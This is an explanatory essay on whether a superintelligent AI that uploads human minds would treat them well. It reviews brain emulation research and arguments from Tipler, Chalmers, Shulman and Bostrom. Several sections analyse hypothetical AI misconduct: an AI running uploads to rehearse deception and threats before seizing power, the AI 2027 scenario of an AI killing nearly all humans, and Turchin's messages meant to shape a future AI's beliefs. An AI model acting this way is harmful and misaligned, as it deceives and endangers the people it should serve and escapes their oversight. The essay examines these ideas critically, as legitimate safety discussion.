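# Would an AI that uploaded human minds treat them well, and is an emulated life better than none?

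## What it would mean for an AI to upload people

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Most proposals rely on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The mind that runs on such a model is called an upload, or emulated person. In the magazine Extropy (1994), the economist Robin Hanson pictured volunteers giving up their old brains, and investors paying for the scans because uploads could work for a living. In another version, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, gains the power to decide humanity's fate. It scans human brains and runs them as software, possibly without people's consent.

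Some people expect an AI to upload human minds and expect the uploaded people to fare well. They reason that an AI probably wouldn't upload people unless it cared about them, or that it would share interests with minds running on the same hardware. Even if neither is true, they think a life inside a computer is better than no life. How plausible these claims are depends partly on what uploading involves and what it would let an AI do.

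### From a brain to a running mind

Hanson compared uploading to "porting" a program. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does, as long as she understands the language it is written in. The brain's equivalent of that language is how small parts, such as neurons and synapses, change state in response to their neighbours. Someone with a good enough model of each kind of part, and a full record of one brain's parts and connections, could build a working copy without knowing how that brain produces a thought.

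*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers go about emulating animal brains. While the animal is alive, they record the activity of its neurons with electrodes or fluorescent indicators to learn how the cells respond and how fast. After it dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Modellers turn the diagram into a program by giving each neuron equations for when it fires and each synapse a strength, then adjust these until the program's activity matches the recordings.

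The program also needs a body, physical or simulated, with senses and with limbs or a voice. Hanson thought an upload without any link to a world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics.

Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the brain behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, lists reconstruction from records among the possible forms of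 uploading, but if the person's brain no longer exists, even a superintelligence could not recover through intelligence alone what the records leave out.

For people with living brains, Chalmers thinks destructive uploading may come first: a technician freezes the brain, records its structure layer by layer and loads the result into a computer. He also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one by one until no original neurons are left. A nondestructive scan would leave the brain intact and produce an upload alongside it. That would require something like a brain scanner fine enough to record individual synapses, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. The difference matters a good deal when an AI is doing the scanning, because the original person is still there if a nondestructive scan goes wrong.

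### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of one male. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. A similar map, BANC, covers the nervous system of a female fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly map.

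Several groups have now run these maps as programs inside simulated fly bodies. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female map, took the neurons' parameters unchanged from an earlier model and trained nothing. Their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, while a network with shuffled connections reached 18%. When they weakened certain synapses the way dopamine does during learning, the fly began to avoid an odour it had approached. They also activated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven passed every test. Some of the others failed because the map does not record electrical synapses. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump acts on the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through an electrical synapse, and the signal got through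 only after the researchers added that link by hand.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran both maps and got weaker results. Sugar made the simulated fly extend its proboscis, and a leg resisted when pushed. But the network never held the body upright, six-legged walking did not emerge, and Muñoz Arias had to add a separate controller for stable flight. He also rebuilt a published odour-navigation experiment that appears, from its description, to be the one by Minnick and colleagues. In his rebuild, a hand-written rule did the navigating, and the network supplied only one number, for how attractive the smell was. The two findings can both be true. The real wiring may be needed to get that number right, as the shuffled networks suggest, even if the rule produces most of the apparent skill.

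The same issue had surfaced publicly some months earlier, in March 2026, when the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and the connectome only switched them on. The foundation added that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is a generic fly, not an upload. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that the team chose the links between brain and body by hand and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. In September, after a wave of hobbyist demonstrations with the male map, the neuroscience writer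 Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of the cells.

Mammals are much further off. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest in a human covers about the same volume, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading a further $7–21 billion, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tracing has since sharply reduced the proofreading needed. Computers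 can already run networks of human size. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) mentions a supercomputer model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum. Such runs mainly test hardware, since nobody has the data to model any actual person.

Those data are the main obstacle. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review in which a University of Warwick team argues that measuring one living brain well enough is harder than computing it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from single cells to cover only a small part of a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as the work takes, so a human upload would probably come from a destructive scan. Scientists would then have to infer the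 neurons' behaviour from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if", likely a few decades away. Bradley and Saad say that it may never be feasible, but that advanced AI could bring it much closer.

A superintelligence might solve all these problems. The omissions in today's models still matter, because an AI could make uploads that are not quite accurate enough, and how well an upload's life goes depends partly on the accuracy of the scan. Hanson expected most early attempts to go mad because they lacked details "like hormonal regulation of emotions", and Eon's fly model largely leaves out hormones.

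### What software makes possible

An uploaded mind is a file that a computer can run as a program, so whoever controls the computer can do things to the mind that nobody can do to a person with a biological brain. They can save a copy as a backup, which Hanson thought would bring near immortality to those who could afford it. They can pause the upload by not running the file, and on waking it may not notice that any time has passed. They can also run the file twice, which makes two people with the same past who then diverge.

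An upload's speed could also be adjusted. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running only 10% faster than normal gains more than a month each year. Hanson considered an upload in a robot body seven millimetres tall, thinking and moving about 260 times faster than a human. Such an upload would experience five years in one week of outside time, which would appeal to anyone who wants a long life but would be alarming if conditions were bad.

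Sotala reports two proposals for keeping an upload productive. One is to edit its brain state so that it no longer feels boredom or fatigue. The other is to save the upload while it is rested, let it work until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved copy, which raises the question of whether the deletion kills anyone. Editing can also remove an upload's wish to reverse the edit. In Sotala's example, an upload stops grieving for its friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive, and may then no longer want to know the truth.

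An AI could use all of these powers as easily to harm uploads as to help them. A caring AI could cure depression or bring someone back after an accident, while a hostile one could torture an upload and, as Hanson noted, leave no direct physical evidence. He also warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, that person might end up as millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". If the AI runs all the hardware, an upload can't escape or call outside police, so its safety depends on what the AI does.

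### Benevolence and good treatment

An AI is benevolent if it wants people's good for their own sake. An AI without that motive could still treat people well for some other reason, but those who are hopeful about uploading tend not to distinguish the motive from the outcome.

Hanson describes good treatment that requires no benevolence. Someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who practises contract law. She agrees if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, meaning one whose goods outweigh its evils for the person living it. A lender advances the price of the hardware and is repaid from the copy's wages. The lender may feel nothing for the copy, who is still glad to exist. But the arrangement lasts only while it is profitable, and Hanson expected copying to push wages down towards subsistence.

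Bradley and Saad imagine the reverse case, in which a company called OpenMind sincerely wants to end wage labour and lengthen human lives. In the year 2080, its staff combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. She takes the computational equivalent of several million years to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and roughly another million to think coherently. The company then secretly places her in virtual test situations, as safety rules require. Emma differs from an uploaded person in that she is a composite of many people. Her makers' goodwill is also towards humanity, and their society mostly ignores the possibility that she has experiences. But an AI that loved the people it scanned could make a similar mistake, and put thousands of failed emulations of them through misery because it wrongly believed that these could not suffer.

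### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the hope runs as follows:

1. An AI that uploads people would be benevolent.
2. Even if it were not, its interests would match theirs once it had uploaded them.
3. The upload would be conscious and would be the same person.
4. An emulated life is better than none.
5. So people should welcome an AI that uploads them.

Either benevolence (premise 1) or shared interests (premise 2) would give the AI a reason to treat its uploads well. Premise 2 is for readers who doubt premise 1, for instance because they accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A good motive does not guarantee a good life, as Emma's case shows. With either premise, we must also assume that the AI knows what is good for uploads and can tell which of its programs can suffer.

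Premise 3 has to hold whichever way the argument goes. If uploads have no experiences, they cannot benefit, whatever the AI's character. An upload could also be conscious without being the person who was scanned. An AI could then fill its computers with happy minds and still have killed everyone it scanned. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a good emulation would be conscious, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan because he is unsure that the upload would be him.

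Premise 4 can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, a decent emulated life is better than none, and the argument still depends on the AI's benevolence or shared interests to make the life decent. Some people mean the stronger claim that any emulated life is better than none, whatever the AI does with it. This version doesn't depend on the AI's motives, but it does require that the upload be conscious, and it must hold even for Hanson's enslaved copies.

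Even so, the argument has a gap. Premise 4 compares an emulated life with nothing, which is the right comparison for a patient about to die or for a population that the AI would otherwise wipe out. But a healthy thirty-year-old woman would lose decades of ordinary life to a destructive scan. To give her a reason to welcome it, someone would have to show that the emulated life is better than the one she already has.

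### Two meanings of "no life"

"None" in premise 4 is also ambiguous. For someone who already exists, it means death, in which a person with memories and plans loses whatever future they would have had. For someone who does not exist yet, it means never existing, so there is no one to be deprived of anything.

Suppose an AI uploads a dying man and later makes a thousand copies of his upload. The man would otherwise have died, while the copies would never have existed. Hanson's lawyer makes the second comparison when she asks whether her copy would think it "better to have existed than not". The case for uploading the man does not settle the case for making the copies. Someone might hold that the AI did him an enormous favour and did the copies none, or might think it was good to make them too.

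The comparison that applies to the dying man depends on premise 3. If the upload is him, the scan saved his life. If it is someone new with his memories, he died, and the alternative for the new person was never to exist. Defenders of the scan could not then appeal to the badness of death and would have to argue from the value of creating new people.

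## The argument that a rational superintelligence would be good to uploaded people

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, makes the most confident case for premise 1, that an AI which uploads people would be benevolent. He thinks survival and reason will make such a mind good without anyone having to build kindness into it. He presented the idea to theologians in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989) as an account of how physics could raise the dead, and expanded it in a bestselling book, *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In 2012 he added an argument specifically about AI.

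### Resurrection at the end of time

Tipler treats a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. The program stops when the brain dies, but another machine could run it again. Much of his theory is about whether the universe will ever contain a powerful enough machine.

Tipler thinks minds will be able to have infinitely many thoughts if the universe ends in the right way. In his scenario, gravity eventually halts the expansion of the universe and pulls everything back together. In a rare class of such universes, all of space and time ends in a single point, which he calls the Omega Point. The collapse heats the universe without limit, so storing each bit of information takes more and more energy. But most collapsing universes shrink faster in some directions than in others, and Tipler calculates that the resulting temperature differences could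 power an infinite amount of computing. The universe would last a finite time, but minds that kept speeding up would never run out of time to think. To survive that long, life would have to spread everywhere and take control of all matter and energy.

These far-future minds could then emulate everyone who has ever lived. They might reconstruct people from old light that still carries traces of them. If too little information survived, they could run every possible human. Tipler estimates that there are about one followed by a million zeros possible human genomes, and that each genome is compatible with a vast but finite number of possible memories. A resurrected woman might have the body she had at twenty and live among her ancestors in a world close to her fantasies, under laws of nature that prevent a second death.

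Tipler admits that a simulated person could not insist on any of this. Her treatment would be "entirely up to the Omega Point", because she could neither force her host to keep her running nor pay it to. He is optimistic for two reasons. Survival near the end will require more and more cooperation, which he says generally goes with altruism, and caring for humanity will by then take only a tiny share of the available resources. So he expects good treatment, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good", though that condition is a large part of what he needed to prove.

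The philosopher John Leslie, reviewing Tipler's book for the London Review of Books in 1995, found other motives in it for resurrecting people. To steer the collapse, engineers would have to exploit chaos, in which tiny disturbances grow into huge effects. Tipler thinks this would require extremely detailed knowledge of the past, including simulations of us. Elsewhere, the engineers seem to resurrect people for the pleasure of knowing about them, or to make up for the miseries of their first lives. Only the last motive is kind, and an AI that emulated people to reconstruct history accurately would have to put them through their illnesses and griefs again.

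Leslie also doubted that the engineers would need people for this, because nudging asteroids onto slightly different courses would be a more practical way to exploit chaos. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy could not see why the owners of such computers would want to emulate people who had actually lived.

A further problem with the argument from cooperation is that it gives a superintelligence no reason to cooperate with uploads. The argument draws on game theory, particularly the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. When the players expect to meet again, cooperating can benefit them both, because each can punish the other's cheating next time. Powerful minds therefore have a reason to cooperate with each other, but an upload can't punish the machine that runs her and may have nothing it wants.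 Cooperation can break down even among equals. In some computer models of the game, cooperators become so trusting that cheats prosper again, and the population swings back and forth between cooperation and cheating.

### The morality Tipler finds in science

In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, Tipler (2012) makes the more ambitious claim that science and rationality contain an ethical system, which would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so".

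Tipler starts from a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman describes the honesty that science demands. A scientist must, for example, report whatever might count against her own result. Tipler points out that these demands are moral commands. He concludes that science, and rational thought in general, rests on ethics, so a program that didn't follow the commands would not be a true AI. He then argues that they yield rules for all rational beings. One rule forbids destroying other rational beings, since that would make the honesty Feynman asks for impossible. He adds that uploads will belong to the community that decides whether to resurrect the rest of us. He expects our descendants to look after us as children look after their parents' health and survival, if the burden isn't too great.

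Tipler seems to have changed his mind about whether values can be derived from facts. According to Oppy, his earlier book held that nobody can derive an imperative sentence, such as "keep people alive", from a declarative one about how the world is. In 2012 Tipler called the distinction between values and facts "nonsense". The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the later argument begins with commands that he thinks scientists already obey. If so, the argument can support only the moral conclusions that follow from those commands.

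The norms of research contain very little about keeping anyone alive. The rule "Report the evidence against your theory" covers how a researcher should treat evidence and readers, but not whether those readers should live. An AI could wipe out humanity and keep honest records of how it did so. Human scientists have designed terrible weapons without faking any data. A good reasoner could even follow the evidence carefully in private and lie to everyone else. Tipler also remarks that a computer program is a series of imperative sentences, but an instruction to add two numbers has no moral content.

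He could reply that inquiry goes better with critics, because one mind may catch another's mistakes. This is true, and it would give an AI some reason to keep other minds around. But a superintelligence would probably get better criticism from a modified copy of itself than from an uploaded human. The argument only gives the AI a reason to keep useful critics, and most people would not be among them.

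In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) says we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run if an AI values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. Such an AI might well want brain scans as data. It could store them without ever running them, or run them only to learn something, such as how people respond to pain.

### Uploads as parents and children

The comparison with families fits some minds better than others. Human children usually care for their parents because humans evolved a capacity for attachment and children become attached to their parents over years of upbringing. An AI has no such history, so it would care about the people who came before it only if its designers or its training produced something similar. Chalmers warns that AIs that evolved by competing to reproduce would not be especially likely to defer to another species.

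Chalmers expects AIs made by emulating human brains to keep roughly the same basic values as the people they came from, so an uploaded daughter would presumably still love her father. Tipler's argument that uploaded children would help their parents would be fairly strong if those children controlled the hardware, but in this scenario an AI controls it. The uploads may reason and talk with the AI, and in that sense form a community with it, without having any say in what it does. They could not have influenced its decision to make the first uploads, because they did not exist yet.

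Hanson has suggested a less sentimental version of the argument, in which humans use contracts to secure the loyalty of machines, as older generations already do with younger ones. Chalmers answered in 2012 that the difference in power would be far greater than between old and young people. Humans might have too little to offer a superintelligence, and it might have little reason to respect their legal system. He compares this to how invading societies have dealt with indigenous ones. Whether a bargain would hold therefore depends on the AI's values, which Tipler hoped to establish by comparing the AI to a child.

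### How much depends on a collapsing universe

Tipler called his theory testable, and its first prediction was that the universe must be closed, meaning finite in size and bound to collapse. In 1989 he thought it premature to accept the theory without confirming evidence, but by 2012 he believed that known physics required the collapse. As Chalmers summarises the argument, black holes would evaporate in a universe that expanded forever, which Tipler thinks would violate a basic rule of quantum mechanics, so the universe must collapse. Intelligence would be needed to steer the universe into the right kind of collapse, and it must be artificial because carbon-based life could not survive the heat.

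Chalmers says he lacks the expertise to assess the physics, but he expects most physicists to question several steps, including the claim that the universe must collapse. He also points out that an AI no more intelligent than a human might be able to do the steering. So even if Tipler's physics were correct, it would not guarantee a superintelligence.

Oppy reported that the consensus in early 1999 favoured an open universe, which would rule out Tipler's theory, though he added that experts had changed their minds about such things before. Evidence that the expansion is speeding up has since weakened the theory further. In the standard cosmological model the universe expands forever, though physicists can't rule out a later collapse because they don't know what drives the acceleration.

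If the universe doesn't collapse, Tipler has no grounds for claiming that computing power will be infinite, that every mind in the universe will need to cooperate, or that someone is guaranteed to resurrect the dead. Recovering the dead was doubtful anyway because, as Leslie notes, scattering scrambles much of the information that light carries. These problems don't affect an AI that scans living people, since it already has their brains. If reason leads every sufficiently intelligent mind to morality, the AI will treat the people it uploads well however the universe ends.

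### Whether reason can choose an AI's goals

That last claim is part of an old dispute in moral philosophy. On one view, which Chalmers takes from David Hume, a being could have any level of intelligence and rationality and still want anything at all. It can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what it wants, but not to decide what to want in the first place. On another view, which he takes from Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral.

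If Kant is right, and if more intelligent minds are also more rational, then an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design ever more intelligent successors, could bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion". Tipler's 2012 argument is Kantian in this sense, though he looks for the moral law in scientific method. Versions of the idea are common enough that *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the objections to worrying about AI.

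Chalmers sees several ways for the Kantian argument to fail. An AI might be superb at prediction and planning without being rational in Kant's sense. Kant may also have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case the claim that a fully rational AI would be moral doesn't apply to an AI that is merely very intelligent. Or reason might constrain an AI's values without making them moral, for instance by ruling out desires that contradict each other. Chalmers sympathizes more with Hume, but says he cannot be certain.

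The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, applies the Humean view to machines: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, or thing wanted for its own sake. "Almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent, or a wish to be stupid, which an intelligent mind could not fulfil and stay intelligent. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. It can also be true even if there are moral truths, because an AI might know that deleting an upload is wrong and not be moved by that knowledge. So people who expect a superintelligence to discover morality also have to show that the discovery would change what it does.

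One objection is that the thesis treats intelligence too narrowly, as skill in reaching goals that are already fixed. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo us in nearly every field, including philosophy, so it could consider whether its own goals are worth having. Perhaps it would give up the bad ones, as people sometimes abandon an ambition after thinking about it.

A defender of the thesis can agree that the AI would ask whether its goals are worthwhile. But to find a goal worthless, the AI needs some standard to judge it by. A man who gives up his ambition to be rich often does so because he notices that it is ruining his marriage, which he also cares about. If an AI's standards come from its other goals in the same way, reflection will make its goals more consistent but may never make it care about people. The Kantian needs a standard that binds every rational mind, whatever it cares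 about. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists, and the prospect of more intelligent machines does not settle the matter.

Chalmers also questions the usual assumption in discussions of AI that an AI's goals are separate from its reasoning, so that designers could change one without changing the other. He accepts that such designs are possible, at least in limited systems, but he doesn't think it obvious that all AIs will work this way, that people do, or that it is an effective way to build an AI. If learning to reason well about human life involves picking up some human concerns, some of the combinations of intelligence and goals that the orthogonality thesis allows may be very hard to produce.

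A related objection on Yampolskiy's list is that people build AIs rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, and a system that learns from what people have written may absorb their values together with their knowledge. I think this is the best of the objections on the question of how likely a hostile AI is, since a goal can be possible without being probable. But it does little to support Tipler's argument, because the AI would be kind as a result of its training, and different training could produce an equally intelligent AI that was not kind. Chalmers points out that makers who rely on learning can only influence the AI's final values indirectly, and that even good values might not survive as each AI designs the next.

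### Which morality a moral AI would follow

Even if Kant is right and reason leads a superintelligence to morality, the correct morality might not favour keeping uploads. Chalmers notes that an AI which reasons its way to its own values might reject its makers' values as irrational. He thinks replacing humanity with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but he sees a case for calling it objectively good, at least if more intelligent and complex lives are worth more. He says humans' chances of survival would be "at best unclear" if an AI valued them only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life.

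In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain how an AI could care about everyone's wellbeing and still leave no resources for humans. They introduce the super-beneficiary, a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". With the same electricity and hardware as a human mind, it gets far more happiness, or more of whatever else makes a life go well.

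Uploads would have some of this efficiency. They wouldn't need food or housing or catch diseases, and they could run faster than a brain. But they would inherit brains that evolved for reproduction, not happiness. Boredom and tolerance wear down most human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal affects that chance nearly as much.

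Someone designing a mind from scratch could leave these limits out and use less hardware. Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else, so a mind built for wellbeing might not need that machinery. An AI could try to give its uploads the same improvements, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy the person's identity or other things we value in human nature.

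To use invented numbers, suppose an AI has enough compute (hardware and the energy to run it) for 1,000 uploads, each of whom enjoys one unit of wellbeing a year. It could instead build minds that need a tenth of the compute and enjoy five units each. It could run 10,000 of these minds, with 50,000 units of wellbeing a year between them, compared with 1,000 for the uploads. Each upload therefore produces one unit a year with compute that could produce 50.

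An AI that wants the largest sum of wellbeing, as the total view recommends, will delete all 1,000 uploads even though their lives are happy. If it hasn't scanned anyone yet, it has no reason to start. It doesn't dislike these people, and it counts their happiness as much as anyone else's. These numbers aren't extreme. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

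They write that a simple utilitarian, who judges actions only by total wellbeing, would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let biological humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and it would conflict with several other moral views.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so the AI has no reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this protects the uploads only until super-beneficiaries exist, because those beings would then have interests of their own and could gain far more from the hardware than the uploads could.

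Someone could also appeal to rights. Shulman and Bostrom note that many moral theories forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit others, however large the benefit. An AI that reached Kant's own morality, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means, would presumably refuse to sacrifice uploads for a greater total benefit. But an upload might not own anything. If the AI owns the hardware, it may regard running her as a gift it is free to withdraw. She can reasonably object if the AI destroyed her brain to make the scan, because it took away her means of living without its help and so can't treat her as a stranger asking for charity.

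Giving uploads priority simply because they are human is harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the idea that we owe more to members of our own community, as states do more for their citizens than for foreigners. But they observe that digital minds could join our community too, perhaps as advisers or assistants. They also endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An AI that followed this principle would not treat uploads as less important than biological humans, but the principle gives it no reason to put them ahead of the designed minds.

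Shulman and Bostrom favour sharing as the solution. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, each side could get most of what it wants, because an advanced civilisation would be very rich. In the example, an AI with enough compute for 100 trillion uploads could give 0.01% of it to 10 billion uploads, more people than are now alive, and lose slightly less than 0.01% of the wellbeing it could have produced.

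Shulman and Bostrom recommend this partly as a bargain between groups that might otherwise fight, and partly as insurance against being wrong about morality. An AI that already controls everything has no need to bargain. It might still want the insurance if it thinks there is a reasonable chance that it owes something to people who already exist. But if it is certain that only total wellbeing matters, it will refuse even this small share, since the hardware for those 10 billion uploads could run 100 billion of its happier minds.

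## The argument that only an AI that cared about people would upload them

Tipler tried to show that every superintelligence would be good. A more modest argument concerns only the AIs that upload people. Scanning a brain takes effort and running an upload takes compute, and a superintelligence has better ways to get its work done. If it uploads people anyway, it probably wants them to live. So even if most possible AIs are indifferent to humanity, as the orthogonality thesis allows, uploaded people could still expect kindness, because an indifferent AI would never have uploaded them.

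The argument comes from debates about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after they die in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. People who sign up can't choose who revives them, so they have reason to wonder what sort of reviver would make the effort.

### From effort to kindness

In *You Only Live Twice*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) urged his readers to sign up for cryonics. "I think that the Future will want you to live," he wrote. He argued that people value human life more than they did in the Middle Ages, and he hoped the trend would continue.

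The argument from effort appears in the comments below his essay. One reader assumed that reviving someone would cost more than raising a new human, and concluded that whoever did it would be looking for a profit. But another reasoned that a society able to revive the frozen would have much cheaper sources of labour, so it would probably do so only out of "moral duty or historical curiosity". This reader also thought revival far more likely in a very good future than in any other, partly because a bad future would probably have no humans in it.

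Other defenders of cryonics apply the same reasoning to a hostile AI. They say that an AI that doesn't care about people will use the atoms of a frozen brain for something else, and that reviving a person just to torture her would waste energy. Some add that technologically advanced societies tend to be better places to live. One commenter on *You Only Live Twice* observed that rich nations don't enslave poor ones, though they could do so more easily than ever before.

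That last point is about humans and may not apply to a future like the one described in *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, where humanity is "watched over by benevolent AI". Human societies became kinder through a history of religion, revolt and argument that a superintelligence need not share.

The point about labour still holds after the change, because a superintelligence would hardly upload people to do jobs that it can do better itself. But the commenter also mentions historical curiosity, which is a different motive from kindness. A laboratory may pay a good deal for a mouse with a particular gene, when it could trap an ordinary one for almost nothing, because its experiment requires that gene and not because the scientists care about the mouse. Similarly, an AI that wants something only a human mind can provide could have a reason to upload people without caring about them,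 even if more efficient workers exist.

Another commenter on *You Only Live Twice* argued that someone would eventually revive the frozen, pointing out that some people want to bring back the mammoth although there is no economic need for one. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody would bother. It also shows that reasons for a revival vary, since few of those people are thinking of what the mammoth would want. The philosopher Tena Thau (2020), who defends government policies to promote cryonics, thinks the most serious objection to her case is that revivers might make people suffer.

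### Studying people and predicting them

An AI might upload people to learn about them. One sceptic in the comments on *You Only Live Twice* described several possibilities. Researchers might extract the historical information from a frozen brain and never revive the person. They might run her mind only in a laboratory, during working hours, when no other project needed the equipment. Or they might copy it to a million schools as a read-only device that a teacher brings into class once a year, so that children can ask it a few standard questions. A read-only mind would keep no new memories, so it would experience each lesson as its first.

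A superintelligence could want to study human minds without caring about people. If humans had built it, they would be its best evidence of how other civilisations behave and what sort of AIs they build. It could learn some of this from stored scans, but it might have to run the scans to find out how people behave in new circumstances.

How it treated them would then depend on what it was studying. Uploads in a study of friendship would have company, while those in a study of grief would lose people they loved. Even good conditions would be part of the experiment. A commenter mentions Ishi, a Native American man whom anthropologists housed in a University of California museum, where he reportedly lived "in evident contentment". After he died, doctors removed his brain, and it ended up at the Smithsonian. The anthropologists had been fond of Ishi, but an AI might not be fond of the people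 it uploaded.

An AI motivated only by curiosity would lose interest in an upload once it had its answers, or once it had built a simpler model that gave the same answers. It could then pause or delete the upload. Another commenter offered his brain to future researchers as practice material, and asked that any mind they made from it have a "mercy switch" to turn itself off. An AI that only wanted the data would have no reason to grant this unless the switch improved the experiment.

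Even a reviver who cares about people may need test subjects. The mission of Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, includes restoring its patients to health. According to Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients*, someone will have to test any revival method on human subjects before using it on the patients, and doing this ethically will require extensive use of computer simulations and whole brain emulations. An emulation that woke up in such a test would exist because someone cared about the patients, but it could not infer from this that anyone cared about the emulation itself.

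An AI that still had living humans to deal with might run uploads to predict what those humans would do. It might want to know whether a general would believe a forged order, or how a city would react to losing its electricity. A destructive scan would kill the general, so the AI would have to scan him without harming him or try the order on uploads of similar people. It could run the same upload through the same hour thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

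An AI with this motive would give uploads short and often frightening lives, because an AI preparing to take power would mostly be interested in how people respond to threats and emergencies. It would lose the motive once humans could no longer interfere with its plans. It might lose it sooner if a model trained on people's messages and past decisions could predict their behavior as well as uploads could, since it would then not need their brains.

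### Keeping people in case they prove valuable

AI 2027, a scenario of how humanity might lose control of AI, has an ending in which an AI scans people's brains but clearly isn't rescuing them. In 2030 the AI, called Consensus-1, releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans are in a memory bank, along with the genomes of animals and plants, and the story doesn't mention anyone being revived.

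An indifferent AI could have a good reason to upload people. It can't recover their brains after destroying them, and it may not yet know whether it will ever want them. Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risk of human extinction, similarly advises future AIs in *Message to Any Future AI* to avoid irreversible changes because they may regret them later. The AI could follow that advice by storing the uploads without running them. Stored people feel nothing, and they are no better off than the dead unless the AI later runs them. It could delete them once it was confident that they would never be useful.

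The AI might upload people so that it could trade their minds to another civilisation that likes humans or collects minds. Until it met one, it would probably keep them in storage, since running them would use compute and gain it nothing. AI 2027 says there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years of the galaxy's edge, so the wait could last tens of millions of years.

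How the uploaded people were treated would depend on the buyer. A civilisation that cared about humans might pay more for people who were living well, which would give the AI a reason to wake them and look after them before the sale. The buyer could also treat them worse than the AI did, if it had a use for humans that the AI never had. The AI's motive ends with the sale, or earlier if it concludes that nobody is coming. Trade also doesn't require the AI to keep everyone, because a buyer who only wants to know what humans were like might be satisfied with a small sample.

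An AI might also keep people because it suspects that someone is watching. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin tries to raise this suspicion by suggesting to the AI that its world may be a simulation inside other simulations, run to test whether it is benevolent. *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (proto.life, 2021) puts the question as "How are you certain you are not in a multilevel simulation". An AI that took this seriously would behave as if something more powerful could always see it.

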